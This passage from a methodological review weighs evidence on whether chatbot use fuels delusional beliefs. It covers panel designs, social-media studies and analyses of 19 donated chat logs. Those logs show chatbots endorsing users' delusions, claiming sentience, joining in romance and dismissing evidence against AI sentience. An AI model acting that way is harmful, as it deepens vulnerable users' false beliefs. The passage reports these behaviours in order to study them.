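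Survey waves that are too far apart can also miss an effect. Suppose that a week of unusually heavy use raises a person's conviction the following week, and that 80% of the rise carries over to each week after that. After eight weeks, 0.8⁷ or about 21% of the initial rise would remain. After a year, 0.8⁵¹ or practically none would. A yearly survey would therefore find no effect, even if the person had been in serious trouble at the time.

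Shorter gaps between measurements are feasible. In *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, an app prompted people up to ten times a day for a week to say how lonely they felt and whether they thought others intended to harm them. The researchers averaged each person's answers over the week, but a study of chatbot users could keep each answer separate and compare its timing with that of the person's conversations. It would also need to ask whether people believed they had special powers or a mission. People becoming manic might ignore the prompts when their answers mattered most.

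### Marginal structural models

Over several months, sleep loss can be both a cause and a result of chatbot use in the same person. Heavy use in January could cause bad sleep in February, which could then lead to more chatbot use that month and stronger false beliefs in March. To estimate the effect of February's use, a researcher has to account for February's sleep. But comparing only people who slept equally well in February would hide any effect January's use had through sleep.

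*Reciprocal effects between loneliness and sleep disturbances from adolescence to mid-adulthood* used surveys from 1995, 2006 and 2017. Most links between earlier sleep problems and later loneliness, or the reverse, disappeared after the researchers adjusted for anxiety and depression. Perhaps anxiety and depression caused both problems. Or poor sleep may have made people depressed, and the depression may have made them lonely, in which case the adjustment removed a real effect.

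A marginal structural model handles this by weighting people differently instead of holding sleep constant. At each wave, the researcher estimates how likely each person was to use the chatbot as much as they did, given their earlier use, sleep and beliefs. The person's weight is 1 divided by that probability, so people whose level of use was unlikely count for more.

In this example, heavy chatbot use has no effect on belief. Of 2,000 people, half slept badly last month. Those who slept badly are more likely both to become heavy users and to develop escalating false beliefs.

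| Sleep last month | Use this month | People | Weight | Weighted number | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Heavy | 800 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Bad | Light | 200 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Good | Heavy | 200 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Good | Light | 800 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1,000 | 2% |

Without weights, 84 of the 1,000 heavy users (8.4%) and 36 of the 1,000 light users (3.6%) escalate, a risk ratio of 2.3. Weighting removes this false effect by making bad sleepers half of each group, which brings the risk to 6% for both heavy and light users.

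Over several months, a person's weight is the product of their monthly weights. If the probabilities of someone's actual use were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in three successive months, the weight would be 1 / (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 12.5. The researcher then fits an equation such as this one to the weighted data:

average conviction at the end = θ₀ + θ₁ × months of heavy use

If the assumptions hold, θ₁ is how much one more month of heavy use would change average conviction. It includes any harm heavy use does by disturbing sleep, because the equation does not hold sleep constant. The method can also handle belief as a cause of later use. If January's conversations strengthen a belief and the belief leads to more conversations in February, the weights for February adjust for the belief without removing the effect of January's conversations.

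The main assumption is that researchers have measured everything that affects both use and later belief. If nobody asked about mania, weighting cannot correct for it. There must also be both heavy and light users among people in every situation. If 99 of 100 manic people use a chatbot heavily, the remaining person gets a weight of 100 and represents how all 100 would have fared with light use. An unusual recovery in that one person could then change the study's result.

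### Panel studies of chatbot users

No published study appears to have measured both chatbot use and delusional or psychotic-like beliefs in the same people over several waves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, included 119 articles, seven of them about AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots' responses to written scenarios. A month later, Nagata and colleagues described the evidence on psychosis as mostly case reports, theory and cross-sectional studies. Bergson and colleagues have called for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs.

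The closest panel studies are about loneliness, well-being, anxiety and depression. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) and *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied young people in China.

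| Study | People | Waves | Earlier exposure | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149, of whom 979 answered every survey | Four, 4 months apart | Social use of chatbots | More emotional isolation, but no significant change in social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, of whom 439 answered again | Two, about 12 months apart | Intensity of use, companionship, self-disclosure | No direct link with well-being |
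| Hu | 1,500, of whom 1,200 completed all waves | Three, about 8 weeks apart | Feeling supported by a chatbot | Less loneliness, but more social anxiety |
| Huang and colleagues | 5,057, of whom 3,843 took part again | Two, in spring and autumn 2022 | Dependence on AI | No link with anxiety or depression |

Folk and Dunn's study has the most waves and comes closest to testing a feedback loop. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and that heavier use tended to precede further isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but heavier use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The isolation measure was a single question, which may have picked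 up short-lived loneliness that the broader, more stable measure missed, or the result may be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

They also asked about major life events such as moving house and breaking up. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between the two. But all the answers were self-reported, so low mood could have distorted both measures.

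Zhang and colleagues link continued use of AI companions to lower well-being, but their evidence that the use came first is weak. More intense use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.509). It did predict more intense use at the second survey, which was associated with lower well-being (indirect effect −0.03, p = 0.025). Since that later use and well-being were measured in the same survey, lower well-being may just as well have led to the use.

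The same applies to their finding that less time with other people accounted for most of the link, because they measured that time at the second survey too. How long someone has used a chatbot may still matter. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but hours of daily use made no difference to how much it fell.

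In Hu's study, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third, but only if they had reported good support from other people at the start. Feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more social anxiety at the next wave. Hu used the ordinary cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between students may have contributed to both results. Hu also measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used chatbots, and a student can feel well supported after a few short conversations.

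Huang and colleagues found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Nagata and colleagues cite this as evidence about generative AI in adolescents. But the surveys took place in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The study's definition of AI included voice assistants and social robots, which could not hold the long, personal conversations people now have with chatbots. The study also had only two waves, and the random-intercept model requires at least three.

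Three of the four studies lost more than a fifth of their participants, and Zhang and colleagues lost 63%. At the start of Huang and colleagues' study, the people who later dropped out differed slightly from the others in anxiety, depression and AI dependence. Dropout would be a bigger problem in a study of delusions, because someone who comes to believe that the researchers are spying on them will probably not fill in the next questionnaire. Losing a few such people could hide a rare effect.

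A panel study of false beliefs would also have to record what people use chatbots for. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, separated conversation and advice from programming, translation and other tasks.

The panels give some support to the idea that distress leads people to use chatbots, and less to the idea that chatbot use leads to distress. Two of them found that distress led to use, whereas evidence for the reverse depended on the measure or on answers from a single survey. This is only indirect evidence about delusions, because a person with a grandiose belief may feel neither lonely nor depressed. The surveys were also too far apart to follow a rapid escalation. With waves four months apart, the Danish student could have answered one survey before he uploaded his diary and the next after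 he had entered hospital, and his answers would not show whether his use or his beliefs changed first.

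## What longitudinal studies of social media found

Panel studies of chatbot users have measured loneliness and low mood but not delusions. Research on older media is more relevant because several teams tracked people's use of social media, games and television and also asked about paranoia or psychotic experiences. Psychotic experiences range from mild suspicion and strange ideas to delusions and hallucinations, and most people who have them never develop a major mental illness. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University in Montreal, has led much of this research.

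### Paranoia from one survey to the next

*Media Use and Its Associations With Paranoia in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder* (Paquin, Ackerman and colleagues, 2024) followed 409 American adults, 189 with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 220 with bipolar disorder. Text messages prompted them to fill in a survey three times a day for 30 days, and they completed about 77% of the surveys. In each survey, they ticked what they had done since the last one, with options including social media, television, music, reading or writing, and other internet or computer use. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they had thought that others might want to harm them or that people are untrustworthy.

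In the between-person results, participants who used social media more often than others were neither more nor less paranoid on average, and the same was true of the other four media.

Within each person, social media use was followed by slightly lower paranoia at the next survey, about 5.5% below what it would otherwise have been (ratio 0.945, 95% confidence interval 0.904 to 0.987). Someone who would have given a rating of 3 would give about 2.8. Paquin and colleagues had expected social media to make paranoia worse. Earlier paranoia did not predict later social media use, and none of the other media predicted paranoia across the whole sample.

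They suggest that social media helps by putting people in touch with friends and family. But a friend's free evening could lead to both a chat on Facebook and a calmer mood, without the chat having any effect. The link could also be due to chance. If none of the five media affected paranoia, there would still be a roughly 6% chance of at least one showing a link this strong. The fall was larger in people with schizophrenia (10%) than in those with bipolar disorder (2.5%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

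This study is good evidence that ordinary social media use does not make most patients more paranoid within hours. It is much weaker evidence about escalation over weeks. Participants had all been out of hospital for at least six weeks when they joined, so the sample did not include people in the middle of a crisis. They ticked "social media" whether they had used it for two minutes or five hours. The questions covered only paranoia, so a participant who was becoming sure of a divine mission could have answered 1 every time.

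How people use social media may matter more than whether they use it. Paquin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Berry and colleagues, in which 44 people, 19 of them with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders, answered six surveys a day for six days. Posting about feelings, venting, and viewing the profiles of people who were not friends preceded higher paranoia, while viewing a newsfeed preceded lower paranoia. If the surveys had asked only whether participants used social media, these opposite results would have been averaged together. However, the sample was small, and the results may partly reflect the kind of people who vent online.

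### Hours spent on media

Several studies looked for changes over months or years instead of hours. *Associations between digital media use and psychotic experiences in young adults* (2024) used the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model described earlier. In Quebec, 425 people aged 18 to 25 reported their psychotic experiences and their daily time on television and streaming, social media and video games. The study had three waves between May 2021 and January 2022.

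People who usually spent more time on digital media also tended to have more psychotic experiences (r = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.53). But when someone's use rose above its usual level, this did not clearly predict a later rise in their psychotic experiences, or vice versa. The results were similar for each type of media and after the researchers adjusted for sleep, exercise, cannabis use and other factors.

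However, the study could have missed a weak effect, because it could measure change only in the 263 of its 425 participants who answered more than once.

*Pixels and perception* (Hein, Zarate and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited 11,876 American children aged about 9 or 10. For each of three yearly surveys, it estimated the strength of the links among six kinds of screen use and seven psychotic-like experiences, accounting for all the other links each time. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the strongest link between any kind of screen use and any psychotic-like experience was 0.037, while the link between texting and social media use reached 0.469.

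Hein and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that texting, along with online videos, appears to be one of the most influential kinds of screen use in the development of psychotic-like experiences. The links between texting and symptoms never exceeded 0.013. Texting came out as important because children who text a lot also use social media and video chat. The researchers analysed each year separately, so they could not tell whether screen use or symptoms came first. Their method shrinks weak links towards zero, so the true links may be slightly stronger than published, but they are unlikely to be large.

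The longest follow-up, *Trajectories of Adolescent Media Use and their Associations with Psychotic Experiences* (Paquin, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024), analysed data from 1,226 of the 2,120 children in a group born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. Participants reported their weekly hours of television, console games, computer use and reading at ages 12, 13, 15 and 17. At 23, they answered 15 questions about whether they had ever had psychotic experiences, each scored from 1 ("never") to 4 ("nearly always").

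Heavier television viewing and reading did not predict more psychotic experiences. Teenagers who played the most video games scored 3% to 7% higher on psychotic experiences than light players, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for mental health at age 12, or for bullying, friendship and parenting at that age. The heavy players had already been more depressed, anxious and bullied at 12, and more of them came from households short of money. In McGill University's *Study finds weak link between adolescent media use and psychotic experiences*, Paquin suggests that some young people turn to games to cope with difficult lives, which would mean that hardship leads to both the gaming and the later symptoms.

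Only one link remained after every adjustment. Teenagers whose computer use rose and then fell sharply scored 4% to 5% higher at 23 than those whose use stayed low. A 5% difference is about equal to answering "sometimes" instead of "never" to one of the 15 questions. Computer use is an unlikely cause, because teenagers whose use stayed high did not have clearly higher scores. Paquin and colleagues think that emerging psychotic experiences may have disrupted computer use in the group whose use rose and fell. Participants most often said their first such experience was in adolescence, at a median age of 15.

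The researchers did not make any of these teenagers give up their computers. If symptoms led the teenagers to do so, their results cannot show what would happen to a healthy teenager whose parents took a computer away. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2024) nevertheless took this group as a sign that simply stopping teenagers from using technology could be useless or even harmful.

The birth cohort study did not measure psychotic experiences at age 12, and its questions at age 23 covered participants' whole lives. Someone whose first psychotic experience came at 11 would therefore be counted as having developed symptoms after using media as a teenager.

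The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which follows people born in and around Bristol in the early 1990s, has data that could support a better study. *Prospective associations between internet use and poor mental health* used participants' reports of their weekly hours online and of ten online experiences, such as being bullied or coming across racist material. *Air and Noise Pollution Exposure in Early Life and Mental Health* used interviews about hallucinations and delusions at ages 13, 18 and 24. Nobody appears to have published an analysis connecting the internet reports to these interviews. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, so they could provide the earlier measure of risk that a study of chatbot users needs.

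ALSPAC's figures show a problem with such measures. At every age, interviewers asked about psychotic experiences since the participant's twelfth birthday, so the share of people reporting any should not fall with age. Yet it fell from 13.6% at age 13 to 9.2% at 18. Some participants who had these experiences must have dropped out, forgotten them or come to describe them differently.

### Problematic use

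Studies of problematic use, which means trouble controlling one's use that leads to distress or conflict, have found larger links than studies of hours of use. *Association of Problematic Internet Use With Psychotic Experiences and Depression in Adolescents* (Narita, Ando and colleagues, 2025) followed teenagers in Tokyo. *Association Between Problematic Online Gaming and Subsequent Psychotic Experiences in Adolescents* (Narita, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2024) examined gaming in Japan. *A bidirectional association between psychotic‐like experiences and problematic Internet use* (2025) surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, six months apart.

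| Study | People | Earlier problematic use | Later psychotic experiences (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narita and colleagues, internet use | 3,171 | Highest third at age 12, compared with the lowest third | Risk ratio 1.65 at age 16 (1.55–1.73) |
| Narita and colleagues, gaming | 1,722, none with psychotic experiences at 14 | High at age 14, compared with none | Risk ratio 2.81 at age 16 (2.50–3.15) |
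| Chinese study | 27,260 | Present at the first survey | Odds ratio 1.44 six months later (1.14–1.82) |

The gaming study most directly addresses the possibility that illness came first, because it excluded everyone who already had psychotic experiences at 14. But its confidence interval is far too narrow. Only 55 teenagers had psychotic experiences at 16, and even if they were split evenly between the two groups compared, the interval should run from about 1.7 to 4.7. The link is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The two Japanese studies share several authors and cover people of similar ages, so their participants may also overlap.

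In the internet study, problematic use at age 12 predicted depression at 16 (risk ratio 1.61) almost as strongly as it predicted psychotic experiences. This suggests a general cause, such as an unhappy home, at least as much as a distorting effect of the internet on people's beliefs. Narita and colleagues estimate that social withdrawal accounted for 9.4% to 29.0% of the link with psychotic experiences.

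The Chinese researchers also tested the reverse direction and found that psychotic-like experiences at the first survey predicted new problematic internet use six months later, with the same odds ratio of 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.66). They also found links in both directions when they looked at delusional experiences separately. Paquin and colleagues cite a study of college students in Taiwan in which those with more paranoid ideas were more likely to develop internet addiction within a year.

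American data show a similar result for gaming. *Situating problematic gaming and psychotic-like experiences in the adolescent landscape of affordances*, by Paquin, Lavallee and colleagues, used the ABCD study to test whether problematic gaming at age 12 predicted psychotic-like experiences at 13. According to McGill University's *Researchers say promoting mental health requires looking beyond screen time*, it did in a sample of more than 6,000, even after the researchers accounted for earlier mental health symptoms and family factors. Adolescents with more support at home and at school tended to have less problematic gaming, but once gaming had become a problem, that support was not enough to offset its link with later psychotic-like experiences.

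These studies don't show that heavier use is more dangerous, because questionnaires on problematic use also measure its consequences. A boy who has begun to suspect his classmates might stop seeing them, play games alone and argue with his parents about the gaming. He may score highly on problematic gaming because of the suspicion, even if he plays no more than his friends. The gaming study's exclusion rule could also have missed him if his suspicion was still mild.

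Mania has received less attention, although it is closer to the grandiose beliefs in many chatbot cases. *Screen time and manic symptoms in early adolescents* followed 9,243 children in the ABCD study. Those who spent more time on screens at 10 or 11 had more manic symptoms two years later, after adjustment for potential confounders. The coefficient was larger for social media (0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.32) than for video games (0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). Sleep duration accounted for 9.0% of the overall link, compared with 47.7% for problematic social media use and 58.0% for problematic gaming. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the pathways must overlap. Children's reports of ordinary screen time are a poor guide to adults who talk to a chatbot all night, but if the same pattern held for chatbots, lost sleep would explain less than clinicians often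 suppose.

### What remained after adjustment

Hours of use had little remaining association with people's difficulties once researchers compared each person with themselves over time or adjusted for earlier difficulties. If a survey finds more delusional ideas among heavy chatbot users, the finding could therefore reflect a difference that existed before they started using chatbots. How much of the difference would disappear under a stricter comparison depends on who uses chatbots heavily, so researchers cannot apply a correction taken from studies of gaming.

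The links with problematic use were more persistent. Losing control of one's use may be what causes harm, and hours may be a poor measure of that loss. The questionnaires may also pick up early illness that the adjustment missed. To distinguish these explanations in chatbot users, a researcher would need logged hours, a separate measure of lost control, and repeated measurements of belief that start before the loss of control or the false beliefs become severe.

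The evidence on reverse causation is also mixed. Symptoms predicted more problematic internet use in China and Taiwan, but did not predict more media use in the Quebec panel or among the 409 patients. In the birth cohort, symptoms may have reduced computer use. Similarly, patients in the search-engine studies searched less than healthy volunteers before their first admission. Reverse causation can hide a harmful effect as well as create a false one. If people use chatbots less as they become ill, a study that measures use shortly before diagnosis will underestimate any harm from chatbots.

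### Feeds and chatbots

Someone who worries about chatbots can argue that these results are irrelevant, because the feedback loop described earlier requires a reply to the user's own idea. A feed mostly shows what other people have written. A television programme is the same for every viewer, so a study of television could not detect the effect of such replies. A woman who suspects that her neighbours are watching her might scroll for an hour without seeing anything about them. If she tells a chatbot, it will reply about them, and if its memory is on, it may bring them up again the following week.

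The finding that social media use was followed by less paranoia is not reassuring about chatbots. If contact with friends and family explains it, chatbot use may not have the same benefit and could even replace some of that contact. In Berry's results, posting about feelings preceded higher paranoia. This gives some support to the worry about chatbots, because posting about feelings is more like confiding in a chatbot than reading a newsfeed is. But the comparison is loose, because people on social media post to other people, who may ignore or contradict them.

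Sceptics reply that people have said something similar about every new medium. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a cycle in which a new technology, such as radio, television or video games, alarms the public and researchers start over, often with the same weak methods. Each technology did have something new. Radio brought strangers' voices into the home, and games responded to what the player did. Social media already has some of the features that worry people about chatbots, since users can post an odd theory, receive approving comments within minutes and see more posts like it the next day.

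This history is a good reason to distrust early correlations, but it doesn't justify assuming that chatbots are harmless. Researchers have not fully ruled out harm from the earlier media either, given the links with problematic use and manic symptoms.

The studies with null results could also have missed a severe effect that is rare. Suppose that a medium made one user in 1,000 severely delusional and had no effect on anyone else. A study of 425 users would have about a 65% chance of including nobody who was affected. A larger study might include one or two of them and still miss the effect, because it would compare averages. On the Quebec study's scale from 1 to 4, even if every affected person went from the lowest score to the highest, the average would rise by only 0.003 points. The differences in the birth cohort, which the researchers considered modest, were around 0.05. Yet for a technology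 with more than a billion users, one in 1,000 would be more than a million people.

The older studies are therefore more useful for planning research on chatbots than for predicting its results. Lonely, bullied or suspicious people can be drawn to a chatbot for the same reasons they are drawn to games, so researchers need the same controls for earlier risk. To estimate the effect of a chatbot's replies, they also need records of what the chatbot wrote and what the user wrote next.

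## What chat logs show about influence between chatbot and user

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote and what the user wrote next, so researchers can use them to study whether a chatbot's replies change what users believe or only echo it, which is a central point of dispute. Two overlapping teams have analysed logs from the same 19 people, who had reportedly been harmed by their chatbot use. Users and chatbots often agree about delusional ideas in these logs, but it is much harder to tell who was influencing whom.

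### The 19 donated logs

Moore and colleagues found some of the people who gave them logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI chatbots, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out logs in other languages, files that were hard to process and logs with no sign of delusions.

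The largest log has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the smallest has 125. Eleven logs have timestamps, and these cover between 346 and 1,006 days. Where the model is known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

Nine logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine contain discussions of AI sentience. One user fell in love with a screenplay character that the chatbot was playing. Another showed the chatbot articles arguing against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed the articles. One person died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

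The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. This difference doesn't establish that the chatbots led users into delusions, because a chatbot can pick up one idea from a user and repeat it in every later reply, and a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short message. Moore was also cautious, saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

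### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked at which kinds of messages were associated with longer conversations. They compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through, and counted how many messages followed each one. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

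This comparison can't show that romance keeps people talking. A conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left at its halfway point, and a conversation of 100 has 50. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly compares long conversations with short ones. The result would look much the same if users and chatbots became romantic only after hundreds of messages. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

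In 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation, the longest conversation came in the first half of the person's chat history, so conversations did not generally get longer as people became more involved.

Within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same, compared with the average across all 19 logs. Romantic messages make up about 21.5% of all the chatbots' messages, but the average participant's share is only 9.1%, so they must be concentrated in some of the larger logs. A romantic message from a user therefore partly identifies whose log it is in, and the 7.4 figure reflects both the chatbot's response and differences between people.

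### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model to separate the chatbot's influence from the user's. They used 390,447 messages from the logs, each labelled as endorsing a delusion or not. Their model has four paths:

- chatbot → user, when a chatbot's delusional message makes the user's later messages more likely to be delusional
- user → chatbot, when the chatbot mirrors the user
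- user → user, when users build on what they have already said
- chatbot → chatbot, when the chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier replies.

The model treats each delusional message as an impulse, a push that is strongest at first and then fades. Every path has a running total of these pushes. For the chatbot → user path, the model updates the total each time the user writes a message:

new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + number of delusional replies since the user's last message)

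The decay rate λ sets how fast the influence fades. For this path it is 0.86, and e^(−0.86) is about 0.42, so 42% of the influence remains after each user message. The model then predicts the log-odds of a delusional message, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a typical participant:

log-odds for the user's message = −2.98 + 1.25 × chatbot → user total + 1.01 × user → user total

If both totals are zero, the log-odds are −2.98, or a probability of 4.8%. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. The chatbot's messages have a similar equation with its own starting value.

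| Path | Coefficient | Half-life (turns) | Added to log-odds of next message | Added over all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot → user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot → chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User → user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The half-life is the number of messages the influenced speaker sends before half of an earlier message's influence has faded. Mehta and colleagues published the coefficients and half-lives, and the last two columns follow from their equations.

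In the model, the user's effect on the chatbot's next message is about 2.4 times the chatbot's effect on the user's next message. The coefficients, 5.68 for users and 1.25 for chatbots, differ by a factor of more than four, but influence fades once before it first acts, and the users' influence fades faster.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. Even this longer-lasting influence has a half-life of only 0.81 turns, which is less than one message. Summed over all later messages, one delusional message from a user still adds more to the chatbot's log-odds than one from the chatbot adds to the user's. The chatbots' average influence was higher (0.38, compared with 0.24 for the users) partly because they wrote delusional messages almost twice as often.

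On average, the strongest path was from a chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones (1.09). In the model, a chatbot that has written a long run of delusional replies has about an 80% chance of writing another, even if the user has said nothing delusional. The chatbot may therefore bring the subject up again after the user drops it.

### How influence accumulates over several turns

Suppose a chatbot sends three delusional replies and then two ordinary ones. To isolate the chatbot's effect, assume that none of the user's messages are delusional.

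| User's message | Reply just before it | Running total | Added to log-odds | Chance that the message is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delusional | 0.423 × (0 + 1) = 0.423 | 0.53 | 7.9% |
| 2 | Delusional | 0.423 × (0.423 + 1) = 0.602 | 0.75 | 9.7% |
| 3 | Delusional | 0.423 × (0.602 + 1) = 0.678 | 0.85 | 10.6% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 0.423 × 0.678 = 0.287 | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| 5 | Ordinary | 0.423 × 0.287 = 0.121 | 0.15 | 5.6% |

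The influence builds up, but each reply adds less than the one before. Even an endless run of delusional replies would add only 0.92 to the log-odds, raising the chance from 4.8% to about 11%. Most of the effect is gone after two ordinary replies.

If the user also writes one delusional message after another, the chance rises to about 72%. Most of that increase comes from the user → user path. The chatbot's replies can therefore start or feed a run of delusional messages, but in the model the user's own earlier messages do the most to sustain it.

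### Testing the chatbot's influence

Mehta and colleagues then removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. If chatbots only echo their users, this simpler model should predict the users' messages about as well. It did worse (chi-squared = 2988.49, 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The three degrees of freedom are the numbers that describe the removed path: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate. If the path were unnecessary and the model's other assumptions held, the statistic would exceed 16.3 in only 1 in 1,000 studies.

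The statistic is so large partly because it covers 180,921 user messages. The improvement per message is small, with the full model giving the actual labels a probability only about 0.8% higher on average (using the geometric mean).

The estimated influence also varied between participants. For the chatbot → user path, the standard deviation was 0.62, half the average of 1.25, so the model implies that a few people were barely influenced. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that this path varied less than the user → chatbot path, which had a standard deviation of 2.39. Relative to the averages, however, it varied slightly more (50% compared with 42%). Nineteen participants are too few to establish whether chatbots influence nearly everyone or mainly vulnerable people.

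### Prediction and causation

The test uses Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second better than the second's own past does alone. Barometer readings Granger-cause rain in this sense, although moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) explains that the method assumes researchers have measured everything relevant. For example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. A researcher who records only those two may find that one predicts the other, even if neither affects the other.

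A hidden common cause can also make influence appear to run both ways. In *Causality Networks*, Chattopadhyay (2014) notes that in physical systems, an unobserved common cause is more likely to produce apparent two-way feedback than a false one-way link. Mehta and colleagues found two-way feedback, so that pattern alone can't rule out a hidden cause.

A very small p-value cannot establish influence on its own. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) applied standard tests to daily COVID-19 figures from 225 countries and regions. The results indicated that confirmed cases led to deaths and that deaths led to confirmed cases, both with p-values of 0.000. The tests were wrong because they treated the countries as independent, although infections spread between them.

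In the chat logs, the most obvious hidden cause is the topic. For example, a user might have two equally long conversations in which no message affects any other. In one, about a cosmic theory, half of each side's messages are delusional. In the other, about recipes, 2% are. Across both conversations, when the user's last message was not delusional, the chance that their next one will be is 47% if the chatbot's reply is delusional and 12% if it is not. The reply improves the prediction only because a delusional reply is more likely to come from the conversation about the cosmic theory.

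Mehta and colleagues' model is vulnerable to this problem. It gives each person their own starting value but has no term for the topic or the conversation, so it can explain a highly delusional conversation only through influence. The user's earlier messages carry some of the missing information, which should reduce the error but not remove it. A change in mood, such as the start of a manic episode, could cause a similar error. Giving each conversation its own starting value would be a useful check, but it would not account for a topic or mood that changes partway through.

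### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors can make a chatbot seem to influence a user when it is only repeating the user's belief. The labelling software missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages. Suppose it misses one, but the chatbot repeats the idea and the software flags the reply. The reply's label then reflects a belief that the user's label missed. If the user mentions the belief again, the reply will seem to have predicted it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free.

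The software also read the three messages before the one it was labelling, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could affect the label on the user's next message. Its instructions were to use the earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but very short messages are often unclear without them.

When the two sides take turns, the three messages before a user's message include the chatbot's last two replies. According to the model's decay rate, 82% of a reply's influence on the user falls on the user's next two messages. Most of the estimated chatbot → user effect therefore lies within the range where the labelling could have created it, and the same is true of the user → chatbot effect. This is less of a problem for each side's influence on itself, because the labelling software was given only one earlier message by the same speaker, and about three-quarters of that influence falls after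 that speaker's next message.

Comparing the labels with human judgements does not solve this, because the human raters saw the same three messages. A better check would be to hide the chatbot's replies, relabel the users' messages and fit the model again. If the path from chatbot to user shrank sharply, some of it probably came from the labelling. However, hiding the replies would also make some short messages impossible to classify.

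When a ChatGPT user dislikes a reply and asks for a new one, the export file keeps both versions as separate branches. Moore and colleagues followed only one branch, usually the one the user had continued. If some users asked for new replies until the chatbot agreed with them, the agreement in the log was partly their own choice. Counting the discarded replies would show how often this happened.

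### No comparison group

Everyone in the sample had delusions, and the researchers excluded logs without any. People who blame a chatbot for their delusions are also more likely to join a support group for chatbot harm than people whose chatbot kept disagreeing with them. So the logs cannot show how often chatbots endorse delusions in general, or whether people whose chatbots do so are more likely to become delusional.

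The sample can still be useful for studying how a delusional conversation develops once it has begun. Mehta and colleagues limit their conclusions to people like their participants, who had relatively severe episodes. They also note that they modelled only endorsements of delusions. A reply that challenged the user was treated the same as one on an unrelated topic, so the results cannot show whether disagreement helps.

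### Turns and weeks

The model tracks influence from one message to the next, but escalation happens over weeks or months. The model resets every running total to zero at the start of each conversation, so if a user finishes one conversation more convinced than before and starts the next in that state, it cannot represent the change.

The effect the model measures is also brief. Almost all of a single reply's influence has faded by the time the user has written five messages, which might take ten minutes.

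The logs with timestamps could show whether any influence lasts beyond a single conversation. Researchers could look at the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the chatbot replies. If these opening messages became more delusional after conversations in which the chatbot had endorsed the user's ideas, that would be evidence of lasting influence. Researchers would need to compare each person with themselves and allow for changes in mood and sleep, which the logs may not record.

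### Replaying conversations to newer models

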